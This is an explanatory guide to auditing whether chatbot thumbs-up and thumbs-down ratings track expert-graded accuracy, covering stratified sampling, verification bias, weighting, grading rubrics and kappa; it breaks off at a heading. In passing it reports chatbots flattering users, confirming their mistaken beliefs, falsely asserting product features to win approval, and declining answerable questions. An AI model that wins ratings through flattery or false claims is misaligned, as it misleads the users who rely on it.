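# How to measure whether thumbs ratings track the accuracy of chatbot answers

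## What thumbs ratings record and what expert grading measures

A thumbs rating is a user's click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath a chatbot's answer. A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that replies to typed requests in ordinary language. Companies that run chatbots collect these clicks and often treat them as a measure of how good the answers are, but an answer can please the user and still be false. To test whether the clicks track accuracy, a company can have experts grade a sample of answers and an analyst compare the grades with the clicks.

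The click is one entry in the feedback telemetry, the log of what users click, copy, regenerate and type in response to answers. A thumbs rating is explicit feedback because the user chose to give an opinion. Analysts infer implicit feedback from behaviour that had some other purpose. A regeneration is a request for a new answer to the same prompt. A copy event is a user copying all or part of an answer. A follow-up correction is a reply in which the user says or implies that the answer was wrong.

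Thumbs ratings are useful to companies because they cost almost nothing to collect, come from real use, and are each tied to a particular answer and its conversation. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company tests candidate models on a small number of users before release and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The post says thumbs ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Cooper and Zafiroglu's *Constraining Participation* (2024) notes that OpenAI also used feedback on non-factual answers, gathered through ChatGPT's interface, to help train GPT-4 to make things up less often than GPT-3.5 did. That feedback was specifically about false answers, though, and a thumbs-down alone doesn't show that falsehood was the problem.

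### One prompt, four outcomes

Suppose a programmer building a pension calculator asks a chatbot, "Is 2100 a leap year?" The correct answer is no. In the Gregorian calendar, a year divisible by 4 is a leap year unless it ends in 00, in which case it must also be divisible by 400, as 2000 is.

| | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Right ("No") | The explanation is clear, or the user knew the rule and wanted confirmation | The user was sure that every fourth year counts, or wanted one word and got four paragraphs |
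| Wrong ("Yes, 2100 divides by 4") | The reasoning looks sound and fits what the user half remembered | The user knows the century rule, or just dislikes the tone |

A user has to know the century rule to reject the wrong answer because it is wrong, but that rule is what the prompt asked for. Most people who could grade the answer well had no need to ask. Users who don't know the rule would have to look it up elsewhere before clicking, and few people do that. Some errors are obvious at once, such as code that fails to run or a link that leads nowhere, and ratings probably track accuracy more closely for these errors than on calendar questions. The bottom-right cell can also include users who gave the wrong answer a thumbs down because they disliked its tone, without noticing the error.

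Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, had the same problem with a coding assistant at Google, where developers rated only 0.6% of turns. A developer may be frustrated by a correct answer they do not understand, or satisfied with a plausible one that is subtly wrong, which the researchers call a fundamental challenge for any evaluation based on feedback. They labelled conversations by hand for perceived satisfaction rather than correctness, because judging correctness would have required fully understanding what each developer was trying to do.

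Answers that are wrong but liked should worry a company most, because they count as successes when it tallies thumbs-up clicks. There is some evidence that this happens in practice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to flag conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for instance where the chatbot confirmed that the user was the target of a conspiracy. In the user feedback data, flagged conversations received thumbs-up clicks at a higher rate than the baseline. In a sample of ordinary traffic, the distorted beliefs came mostly from the chatbot agreeing with what the user already thought, and outright fabrication was rare. The study did not measure accuracy, since the flags covered whole conversations and no expert checked the facts. The users who gave ratings had also selected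 themselves. Still, the results suggest that the wrong answers people like are the ones that agree with them.

Expert-graded accuracy is the share of answers that qualified graders, using a written standard, judge free of material error. A grader checking whether 2100 is a leap year can look up the rule, ignore the answer's tone and take their time, because they have no pension calculator or other task waiting on the answer. This removes most of the reasons for a mistaken rating. However, the grader sees only the log and can miss facts about the user's situation. For example, suppose a user working out church feasts said earlier in the conversation that they were using the Julian calendar, in which 2100 is a leap year. The user would be right to dislike an answer saying that it isn't, but a grader who saw only the last message would mark that answer correct.

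### The click comes before the outcome

The wrong answer will not conflict with the calendar until 2100. Most errors show up sooner, but often after the user has already rated the answer.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how much the wait can matter. They had 200 people shop online with the help of a chatbot. Each shopper got a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could not see the products' features and had to ask. After deciding whether to buy, the shopper rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and the shoppers rated a second time. Half of them had dealt with a model trained on immediate feedback and half with a model trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome. (For the training itself, another language model played the shopper.)

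The first ratings were almost identical, at 3.74 for the immediate-feedback model and 3.69 for the other. Once the outcomes were known, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The researchers also scored each shopper's outcome, giving −1 for buying something that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying something suitable at the lowest price. The immediate-feedback model averaged −0.16 and the other model 0.43. A company with only the first set of ratings would have judged the two models equal or slightly preferred the worse one.

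These ratings used a five-point scale instead of thumbs. The score measured how well the purchase turned out, which in this case is a close but imperfect measure of whether the chatbot's statements were true. In one of the researchers' examples, a model trained on immediate feedback said that products had 8K resolution when they did not.

### Two questions that sound alike

Whether thumbs ratings track accuracy can mean two things. The answer-level question is whether disliked answers are more often wrong, which a team needs to know when it is looking for bad answers to fix. The version-level question is whether ratings rise when accuracy rises between model versions, which a team needs to know when it is deciding whether to release a new model. The example below uses invented numbers to show how ratings can track accuracy in one sense but not the other. For simplicity, it assumes that every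 answer gets a rating.

| Case | Version | Accuracy | Right answers disliked | Wrong answers disliked | All answers disliked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old | 80% | 10% | 30% | 14% |
| A | New | 90% | 20% | 40% | 22% |
| B | Old | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | New | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In case A, the new version is more accurate but curt, and users like all its answers a little less. In both versions, users still click thumbs-down more often on wrong answers than on right ones, so the clicks remain useful for finding errors. But the overall thumbs-down rate rises from 14% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%) to 22% while accuracy improves by ten points. In case B, the new version is more accurate and faster, and users react only to speed. Ratings and accuracy rise together, but a disliked answer is no more likely to be wrong than a liked one. If the company later released a faster but less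 accurate version, ratings would rise while accuracy fell.

In the shopping experiment, the two models received similar first ratings, although the value of the purchases differed widely. Among shoppers who used the hindsight-trained model, those who gave higher first ratings tended to get better outcomes (p = 0.0005), but Liang and colleagues found no significant link among those who used the immediate-feedback model (p = 0.47). Whether ratings track accuracy from one answer to the next may therefore depend on the model, so a company that tested this on an older, more truthful version could not assume that the result still holds. User approval has also been a poor guide to a new version's quality outside the laboratory. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that test users had liked, then began withdrawing it within days because it flattered people.

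### How the buttons shape who clicks

Most users neither see the rating buttons nor use them, so the rated share, which is the fraction of all answers that receive any thumbs rating, tends to be tiny. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) gives a rated share of under 2% for reports from Asta, a set of AI tools for scientific research, and measures success by clicks on links instead. With a share that small, it matters which answers get rated. If they differ systematically from the unrated ones, the result is selection bias, and the design of the buttons is one of its causes.

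In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined these designs in a joint project with the online marketplace eBay. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features, 8 of which offered no way to give feedback. They then had 24 eBay employees assess the usability of a selection, and watched 13 eBay buyers and sellers try out a prototype.

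Placement affected whether people noticed the buttons. Every participant noticed thumbs directly below an answer, while some missed thumbs laid over an image. Buttons were harder to find when they were in a menu or appeared only on hovering or long-pressing. Some products collected feedback on the web but not on the phone. Others collected positive and negative feedback on the web but only negative feedback on the phone. In this second group, a shift of traffic towards phones would change the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down even if the model stayed the same.

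Participants also disagreed about what the thumbs were for. They readily used them for unhelpful or irrelevant answers, but when a scenario seemed serious or technical, some looked for a way to report the problem instead. Thumbs-down ratings may therefore miss the most serious errors. Some participants thought the buttons rated the text just generated, and others the whole feature. Many products show a list of reasons after a click, but these lists help less than one might hope, because the eBay evaluators found "irrelevant" and "inaccurate" hard to tell apart.

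Frik and colleagues recommend disabling the thumbs once a user has sent feedback, with perhaps five to ten seconds to undo it, because participants found a reusable button confusing. This is sensible interface design, but it creates a problem for studying accuracy because users who later discover an error cannot change a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down.

The eBay project did not measure click rates. It asked thirteen people to imagine a problem, which can show what users notice and how they interpret it, but not how many would click. An older, rougher source on who gives ratings is a survey of 526 ChatGPT users that Cooper and Zafiroglu ran in May 2023. Daily users were more likely than others to have given thumbs ratings, though the association was weak (Cramér's V of 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1). Of the 78 respondents who had given no feedback through the interface, about a third did not know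 that they could. ChatGPT at that time also asked users who regenerated an answer whether the new one was better or worse, which invited extra feedback when someone had wanted another answer. The survey cannot show what share of answers users rate, because the researchers sought out early adopters who gave feedback.

Some people cannot rate answers because their organisation's administrator has not allowed it. Owners of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans control whether members can send thumbs ratings, according to Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans*. In the Playground, where developers try out OpenAI's models, feedback is off by default, and OpenAI describes a thumbs-down button for organisations that turn it on. Privacy concerns may stop other people from rating. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that a rating in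 ChatGPT can allow the entire conversation to be used for training, even if the user has opted out of training. It is unclear how many people this deters, but most of the eBay participants were unmoved by the privacy notice they read.

The interface can also change how much feedback users give without making the product seem better to them. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), participants gave significantly more feedback when the chat window had built-in aids for giving it, but they rated their productivity about the same as with ordinary ChatGPT (3.65 against 3.63). The study looked at typed feedback rather than thumbs, but the same caution applies to comparing any two versions of a chatbot that also have different feedback buttons.

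### The steps of an audit

1. Decide whether the audit is to answer the answer-level question, the version-level question or both. Record where the buttons sat during the period, on which devices, and which accounts had them switched off.
2. Count the thumbs-up, thumbs-down and unrated answers in the log, and work out the rated share.
3. Draw a stratified sample, meaning a separate random draw from each of those groups. A simple random sample would contain hardly any rated answers.
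4. Hide the clicks from the graders. Have at least two qualified people judge each answer independently against the written standard, and calculate inter-grader agreement, which is how often they reach the same verdict, corrected for chance.
5. Apply weighting, so that each graded answer counts in proportion to how many answers in the full log it stands for. Without it, a sample rich in thumbs-down answers gives a misleading error rate for the product.
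6. Compare clicks with grades. Work out how strongly "thumbs-down" and "wrong" go together, what share of the disliked answers are wrong, and what share of the wrong answers anyone disliked.
7. For the version-level question, repeat the grading on several model versions and set each change in accuracy beside the change in ratings. A single pair of versions can agree by luck.
8. Test regenerations, copy events and follow-up corrections against the same grades. Grading is the expensive part, and this step reuses it.

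## Choosing which conversations to grade

A team that grades a few hundred answers, all of them rated, can test those ratings but may leave out nearly all of what the product wrote. Users rated only 0.6% of answers from Google's coding assistant and under 2% of Asta's. The rated answers are also unusual. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, describe people as rating mostly when something delighted them or, far more often, when something broke. Companies add to this imbalance when they ask for feedback. Frik and colleagues found that products almost always requested negative feedback, but requested positive feedback much less often or in less detail.

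Users also cannot report errors they don't notice. Most people who miss an error won't rate the answer, so most unnoticed errors are in unrated answers. A team has to grade some of the unrated answers to estimate how many such errors there are.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests. Doctors biopsy patients whose scans look abnormal but few of the others, so nobody knows how many cancers the scan missed. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with a hypothetical screening programme for 500 people.

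| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Cancers expected if all had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But 5 of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, and at that rate, 50 of all 400 patients with normal scans would have it. The same calculation for patients with abnormal scans gives 67 cancers. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983.

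For a chatbot, a thumbs-down corresponds to an abnormal scan, and an expert's grade corresponds to a biopsy. A company that grades only rated answers will overestimate the share of errors its users catch, for the same reason that the uncorrected figures overstate how well the scan detects disease.

De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the correction works only if the choice of whom to check is effectively random among patients with the same test result. That is doubtful in a hospital, where doctors also go by symptoms and history, and the data cannot show whether the condition holds. A company auditing its chatbot, by contrast, can meet the condition by drawing unrated answers at random. Catalog of Bias' *Verification bias* similarly suggests giving the reference test to a random sample of participants in clinical studies.

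A team that only wants to know what share of disliked answers are wrong can grade a random sample of them. De Groot and colleagues explain that if the choice of whom to check depends only on the test result, the estimated share of positive results (here, thumbs-down ratings) that are correct is unbiased. To learn how many wrong answers didn't get a thumbs-down, the team also needs to grade unrated answers.

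It also needs a decent number of them. In the screening example, finding 1 cancer instead of 2 among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would raise the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a real case, a 2004 study by Dannecker and colleagues of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer. The study found no missed cases among the women checked and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have lowered that to 70%.

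When a chatbot is very accurate, even a large sample of answers contains few errors, so the estimated error rate is imprecise. If experts grade 800 unrated answers and find 8 wrong, the estimated error rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 2%. Any estimate of the share of errors that users catch would then be uncertain by a factor of four or five.

Using a cheaper method to grade the unrated answers, such as a language model, while experts grade the rated ones creates a different bias. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a bedside test for elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test were supposed to have an X-ray, and those who passed were supposed to get a phone call about a week later. Some who passed had an X-ray anyway, which allowed a correction. Judged by X-ray alone, a pass was less reliable than the study had reported, and fell short of the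 97% that doctors wanted before ruling out a fracture. An audit with two kinds of grader would have the same flaw, because a difference between the grades of rated and unrated answers might come from the graders.

### Correcting the ratings without grading anything

Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco propose a cheaper method. Their software groups conversations into topics by the similarity of their text, estimates quality within each topic from the ratings, and averages those estimates, weighting each topic by its share of all traffic. If people who ask about billing rate answers ten times as often as people who ask for recipes, the weighting keeps the extra ratings from giving billing too much influence on the average.

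Reweighting by topic, however, does not correct for selection within a topic. Suppose a topic has 1,000 answers, 10 rated thumbs-up and 10 rated thumbs-down. Those counts could arise if half the answers satisfied users and one user in 50 clicked, whether satisfied or not. They could also arise if 900 answers satisfied users, and one in 90 satisfied users clicked compared with one in 10 dissatisfied users.

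The researchers tested their models on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the truth and simulating users who rated selectively. The plain average of the ratings differed from true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Models with only weak assumptions about who clicks were off by 22 to 33 points. The error fell to between 4 and 13 points when the researchers specified roughly how often users give a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down outweigh thumbs-up.

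They say that an operator can get both facts from the feedback log, but the log gives only the number of clicks. To calculate how readily dissatisfied users click compared with satisfied ones, the operator would need to know how many users were dissatisfied, which is what the method is meant to estimate. The method also estimates satisfaction rather than accuracy. It may be useful between audits, but it can't replace grading a random sample.

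### Strata and weights

The following example is invented, including the experts' findings. In one month, a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers. Users give 4,800 of them a thumbs-up and 1,200 a thumbs-down, and leave the other 994,000 unrated. The company can afford to grade 1,600 answers. If it drew them at random from the whole log, it could expect about eight with a thumbs-up and two with a thumbs-down, far too few to judge whether ratings track accuracy. It therefore treats the three groups as separate strata and randomly draws 400 thumbs-up, 400 thumbs-down and 800 unrated answers.

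| Stratum | Answers in log | Graded | Wrong | Margin of error | Weight | Estimated wrong in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 4,800 | 400 | 48 (12%) | ±3.2 points | 12 | 576 |
| Thumbs-down | 1,200 | 400 | 160 (40%) | ±4.8 points | 3 | 480 |
| Unrated | 994,000 | 800 | 120 (15%) | ±2.5 points | 1,242.5 | 149,100 |

The margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found wrong and n is the number graded. If the company repeated the draw many times, about 95% of the ranges it calculated this way would contain the true rate. The formula assumes that the sample is a tiny part of its stratum. But the experts graded a third of that month's disliked answers, so the margin for those answers is closer to 3.9 points.

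Each graded answer's weight is one divided by its chance of selection. A disliked answer had a 400 in 1,200 chance, so each graded one stands for 3 in the log. Each graded unrated answer stands for 1,242.5. Adding up the weights of the wrong answers gives an estimated 150,156 wrong answers in the month, an error rate of 15.0% (±2.5 points). Among rated answers alone, the estimate is 1,056 wrong out of 6,000, or 17.6% (±2.7 points). Dividing the 328 errors by the 1,600 graded answers without using the weights would overstate the error rate, giving 20.5%.

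In this example, the rated answers appear 2.6 points less accurate than the unrated ones, but the margin of error is 3.7 points, so the gap could be chance. Even if there were no gap, grading only the rated answers would mislead the company. It would conclude that users had disliked 45% of the wrong answers (480 of 1,056), when the share across the whole log is about 0.3% (480 of 150,156). Correlation statistics computed from these counts also depend on the unrated answers.

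Spending half the grading budget on rated answers makes the estimate of the overall error rate less precise. A simple random sample of 1,600 would have estimated it to within about 1.8 percentage points instead of 2.5. A company that cares only about overall accuracy is better off with the simple random sample, but it would learn almost nothing about whether its thumbs ratings track accuracy.

All three strata have to come from the same weeks and the same model version. Companies may keep some conversations longer than others, which can skew the comparison without anyone noticing. Anthropic keeps thumbs data longer, according to Sharma and colleagues. In a log like that, the older months could consist largely of rated conversations, and comparing them with recent unrated ones would confuse the effect of rating with that of date. It also helps to wait a few days before drawing the sample,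 so that answers rated late don't count as unrated.

### Splitting by topic and stakes

Even if the overall error rate is 15%, the rate could be much higher on questions where mistakes are dangerous. Suppose 2% of the unrated answers are about doses of medicine. A random draw of 800 would include about 16 of them, and if 15% of those were wrong, the margin of error would be more than 17 points either way. The company could instead make dosage questions a separate stratum and give them 200 of the 800 places. The margin for dosage questions would shrink to about 5 points, while the margin for the overall error rate would grow only from 2.5 to 2.8 points. Each graded dosage answer would then have a weight of about 99, and each other graded answer in the draw about 1,624.

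The team needs a topic label for every answer in the log, because the weights depend on the size of each stratum. A language model can do the labelling. For *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, researchers had GPT-4.1 label 30,000 queries by intent, phrasing and field of study, among other things. Some labels will be wrong, but this doesn't bias the overall error rate as long as the team weights each answer by the stratum it was sampled from, even if a grader later decides it belonged in another. Wrong labels do make the results for single topics less reliable.

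Each added variable multiplies the number of strata. Three kinds of click, five topics and two levels of stakes make 30 strata, with about 53 graded answers in each, and some thumbs-down strata may have almost no conversations to sample. Splitting is worthwhile only where someone will act on the separate result. For most products, that probably means separating one or two high-stakes topics and grouping everything else together.

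### Several answers from one user

The margins above treat graded answers as independent, but answers to the same user are often alike. Someone who spends a week asking about an obscure programming library may get the same mistake twenty times. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity. It is 0 if two answers to the same user are no more likely to be both right or both wrong than answers to two different users, and 1 if each user's answers are all right or all wrong.

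With m answers from each user, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With three answers per user and an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. The 400 disliked answers would then give only as much precision as about 286 independent ones, and their margin of error would widen from 4.8 percentage points to 5.7. The ICC of 0.2 is invented, like the rest of the example, but a team can estimate its own once it has graded several answers from each of a few dozen users.

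Sampling many answers from few users can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Nam and colleagues drew 372 developers at random, a number they chose to give a 5% margin of error, and analysed all of their roughly 36,000 turns, about 97 per person. That margin applies to statements about developers, such as the share who came back the following month. For statements about turns, an ICC of 0.2 would produce a design effect of about 20, making the sample equivalent to some 1,800 independent turns. They also excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests, a cut-off based on the median, so the results describe the heavier users. An accuracy audit should include light users, since they may ask different questions and be less able to spot a bad answer.

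Capping the number of answers per user limits how much any one person can influence the sample. The cap is useful for thumbs-down ratings because a few irritated people can supply a large share of the clicks. It hardly affects the unrated stratum in the example, where even a user with 300 answers would contribute, on average, a quarter of an answer to the sample.

The cap also changes the weights. Suppose the company first keeps at most three disliked answers per user, chosen at random, which reduces the 1,200 to 800. It then draws 400 of the 800. An answer from a user who clicked thumbs-down once had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so its weight is 2. An answer from a user who clicked it 30 times had a 3 in 30 chance of being kept and then a 1 in 2 chance of being drawn, so its weight is 20. Without this adjustment, the audit would undercount the problems that heavy clickers had.

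Very uneven weights make the estimate less stable, because a few answers can swing it. Medical statisticians face the same problem in their own corrections. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, set out to improve an earlier inverse-probability method that had low bias but larger standard errors than its rivals. A cap of three to five is usually a better compromise than a cap of one, which would give very large weights to the people who click most often.

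### Consent, privacy and context

Grading lets strangers read users' conversations, and a click on a thumb is weak evidence that the user agreed to that. Most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined did not say who would see the feedback, or whether a rating sent only the last prompt or the entire chat. Many participants expected the company to receive the exchange that led to the problem, but only two mentioned data they hadn't typed in, such as their location or purchase history. Users who rated nothing have sent no feedback, so permission to grade has to come from a setting or agreement that covers both rated and unrated conversations.

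Using different consent rules for rated and unrated conversations also biases the sample. If a company applied ChatGPT's training rule to audits, so that a rating could override an opt-out, users who had opted out would appear only in the rated strata. The simplest fix is to draw every stratum from users who have agreed to have their conversations reviewed.

The results then apply to users whose answers the team can review, and the team can calculate how much the other users' answers might change the overall error rate. For example, if 10% of answers are unavailable and experts find 15% of the rest wrong, the overall error rate is 14.5% assuming 10% of the unavailable answers are wrong, or 16.5% assuming 30% are.

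The Asta researchers released only logs from users who had opted in. They replaced report identifiers with scrambled codes and dropped the less than 1% of queries in which a language model detected personal information. They kept pseudonymous user identifiers for their own analysis but left them out of the public release. An audit needs similar internal identifiers to apply the cap and estimate the ICC.

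Dropping whole conversations because they contain personal details is riskier in an accuracy audit than in a public dataset. Such details probably turn up most in medical, legal and financial questions, where errors do the most harm, so the team should count what it drops in each stratum. Where possible, it should replace the details and keep the conversation. A placeholder can stand in for a name, but a grader needs a child's age and weight to check a dose, and the country and year to check a tax answer.

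Researchers should sample single answers but extract the conversation around each one, because an earlier message may clarify the question, for example by showing that the user meant the Julian calendar. Graders also need any attached files, the documents the chatbot retrieved and the date of the answer, since a statement about a tax threshold can be correct in March and wrong by May. When Nam and colleagues labelled satisfaction, they read the turns before and after each message. For grading accuracy, it is better to keep the user's next message in a separate file, because a reply of "that's wrong" would reveal the user's opinion before the grader had formed one.

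## Grading the sampled answers for accuracy

The 1,600 answers in the invented sample cover whatever people asked that month, so no one person is qualified to grade them all. The team can use its topic labels to send each answer to a suitable grader, such as a pharmacist for doses or a programmer who can run the code. A careful generalist with a search engine can grade the leap-year answer. Graders should decline answers outside their field, because a non-specialist will miss a plausible error for the same reason the user did.

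Each grader sees the question, the earlier conversation and the answer, but not the user's click, the model version or the user's next message. A grader who knows that a user disliked an answer will look harder for faults in it, and the audit may then find a link between clicks and errors that the graders created. A grader who knows which version is newer may expect it to be better. The team should also shuffle the thumbs-up, thumbs-down and unrated answers together, so that if a grader becomes stricter or more tired over the weeks, the change affects all three strata evenly.

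Faneli, Scherer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Small Language Model Versus a Large Language Model*, had three glaucoma specialists grade ChatGPT's and a smaller model's answers to 35 common patient questions. The researchers concealed the models' names, shuffled the answers and converted them all to plain text, because formatting can reveal which chatbot wrote an answer. Auditors of real traffic may need to keep tables and code blocks, but they can put every version's answers into the same layout.

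Graders can sometimes work out what a label said even after it has been removed. In *From product scoring to online language processing*, Wu, Mohd Kasim and Abd Razak (2026) removed the condition, participant and session labels from 382 AI-written feedback messages before two English teachers graded them. One kind of message averaged 79 words and the other 234, so the teachers could probably tell them apart anyway. Graders could tell a curt model version from a chatty one just as easily. The team can ask graders at the end to guess which version wrote some of the answers, and if they guess well, it should treat small differences between versions with suspicion.

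### What counts as wrong

Both panels graded accuracy on three levels, and the error rate depends heavily on whether the middle level counts as an error. The glaucoma specialists called an answer "poor" if its inaccuracies could significantly mislead patients, and "borderline" if it had possible errors that were unlikely to mislead or harm anyone. By consensus, they graded 6 of the 70 answers poor and 18 borderline, so the error rate is 9% counting only the poor answers and 34% counting both. The English teachers found 7 messages inaccurate and 43 partly accurate, which gives an error rate of 2% or 13%.

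The rubric therefore has to define a material error before grading starts. A workable definition is a false statement or omission that would lead someone relying on the answer to a wrong conclusion or action on what they asked about. The rubric below builds on that definition.

| Verdict | When it applies | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Nothing false or missing would mislead the user on the question; the grader notes any small slips | Right |
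| Wrong, moderate | The answer has a material error, but the cost is small or easy to undo | Wrong |
| Wrong, severe | The answer has a material error that could damage health, money, legal standing or data | Wrong, and also reported separately |
| Correct refusal | The chatbot declines or admits ignorance where a qualified person would too | Right |
| Needless refusal | The chatbot declines a question that it could have answered | Left out of the rate and reported separately |
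| Cannot be determined | The grader lacks the context, or the sources don't settle the matter | Left out of the rate and reported separately |

Omissions need a strict test because an expert can always think of something to add. An omission is material if it makes the rest of the answer misleading. Suppose a user mentions taking a cold remedy and asks for the dose of a painkiller that the remedy already contains. An answer that gives the normal dose without a warning is wrong, even if every sentence in it is true.

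The verdict "cannot be determined" keeps graders from guessing, but it can hide errors if they use it often. If experts had given that verdict to 40 of the 800 unrated answers and found 120 others wrong, the error rate would be 15.8% with the 40 left out, 15% if all 40 were right, and 20% if all 40 were wrong. The team should report the range from lowest to highest for each stratum, because disliked answers may well be harder to settle.

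Correct refusals include answers that reject a false premise. If a user asks what day of the week 29 February 2100 falls on, the right answer is that the Gregorian calendar has no such date. Needless refusals contain no false statement, so counting them as wrong would mix unhelpfulness with inaccuracy. But counting them as right would give a perfect score to a chatbot that refused everything. Refusals can make up a large share of responses. In OpenAI's own tests, reported in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of short factual questions correctly and 26% wrongly without web access, while the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer model didn't answer more questions correctly, but it declined about half of them.

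### Whole answers and single claims

Graders can judge an answer as a whole or split it into claims and check each one. The two methods can give very different results, for example when two chatbots answer the leap-year question and each adds some background.

| Claim | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether 2100 is a leap year | Yes (false) | No (true) |
| Whether 2100 divides by 4 | Yes (true) | Yes (true) |
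| The rule | Every fourth year is a leap year (false) | Century years must also divide by 400 (true) |
| Who introduced the calendar | Pope Gregory XIII (true) | Pope Gregory XIII (true) |
| When | 1582 (true) | 1592 (false) |
| The extra day | 29 February (true) | 29 February (true) |
| Length of a leap year | 366 days (true) | 366 days (true) |
| Whether 2000 was a leap year | Yes (true) | Yes (true) |
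| **Wrong claims** | 2 of 8 (25%) | 1 of 8 (12.5%) |
| **Whole answer** | Wrong | Right, with a slip |

Three-quarters of the claims in Answer A are true, but the answer is no use to the programmer. Adding ten true facts about the calendar would cut its claim-level error rate from 25% to 11% without correcting any of its errors. Calling an answer wrong if it contains any false claim has the opposite fault of penalising length. If 5% of claims are false and errors are independent, 40% of ten-claim answers contain at least one error, compared with 64% of twenty-claim answers.

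Measuring the share of claims that are wrong, rather than the share of answers with a major error, can change which model looks more accurate. When OpenAI graded answers to prompts resembling real ChatGPT traffic, 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, against 12.9% of GPT-4o's. But 22.0% of o3's answers had at least one major error, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. o3's answers also contained more correct claims on average (7.7 against 6.8), so each answer had more chances to include an error. The gaps are small, and OpenAI's chart shows no margins of error.

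Scoring answers by the points they cover also favours longer answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that longer answers have more chances to earn credit on HealthBench, a set of health questions with scoring rubrics, and reports scores adjusted for length. GPT-5.1 scored slightly above GPT-5 before the adjustment (64.2 against 63.1) and well below it afterwards (50.9 against 57.7).

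A thumbs rating applies to a whole answer, so graders should also give a verdict on the whole answer. They should mark the false claims first so that a second grader can see where the two disagree. The marks can't replace the overall verdict because they don't show what the answer left out.

### Grading twice and settling disagreements

Ideally, two people would independently grade each of the 1,600 answers. If a team doesn't have the resources for that, a second person should grade a random share from each stratum. Suppose two graders each judge the same 200 answers.

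| | Grader 2: right | Grader 2: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1: right | 150 | 12 | 162 |
| Grader 1: wrong | 8 | 30 | 38 |
| Total | 158 | 42 | 200 |

They agree on 180 answers, or 90%. But most answers are right, so they would often agree even if they marked at random. Grader 1 says "right" 81% of the time and grader 2 79%, so chance alone would produce 0.81 × 0.79 + 0.19 × 0.21 = 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the graders achieved:

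kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

Kappa falls when errors are rare. If the graders had agreed that 176 answers were right and 4 wrong, and split the 20 disagreements evenly, they would still have agreed on 90%, but kappa would be only 0.23. The team should therefore publish the table along with kappa, and calculate kappa separately for each stratum, since disliked answers are likely to contain more errors. In the first table, the graders agreed on 30 of the 50 answers that at least one of them called wrong, so agreement was only 60% on the verdicts that matter most to the audit.

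Agreement that isn't corrected for chance can make graders look more consistent than they are, as it did for the glaucoma panel. Faneli and colleagues reported "partial agreement" of 94.3%, presumably the share of answers on which at least two of the three specialists agreed. Random marking with the same mix of grades would have produced about 91%. The panel's Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more graders, was 0.28. The English teachers' weighted kappa for accuracy was 0.79. Weighted kappa treats "accurate" against "partly accurate" as a smaller disagreement than "accurate" against "inaccurate".

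Training the graders probably helps. Before two raters scored the students' essays, which was a separate task, Wu and colleagues gave them four to five hours of training and had them practise on 30 essays. Auditors can do the same for accuracy grading, using answers from outside the sample, and rewrite the rubric wherever practice grades repeatedly differ for the same reason.

The teachers sent disagreements to a third, senior teacher, while the specialists took the majority grade or, if all three differed, the lowest. Taking the lowest grade is cautious for medical advice, but it raises the measured error rate. In an audit with right-or-wrong verdicts, a third grader who hasn't seen the first two grades can break every tie. The team should calculate kappa from the original grades, because agreement after a discussion doesn't measure how reliably people apply the rubric on their own. Any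 remaining random grading mistakes will weaken the measured link between thumbs ratings and accuracy.

### Why crowd workers can't stand in for experts

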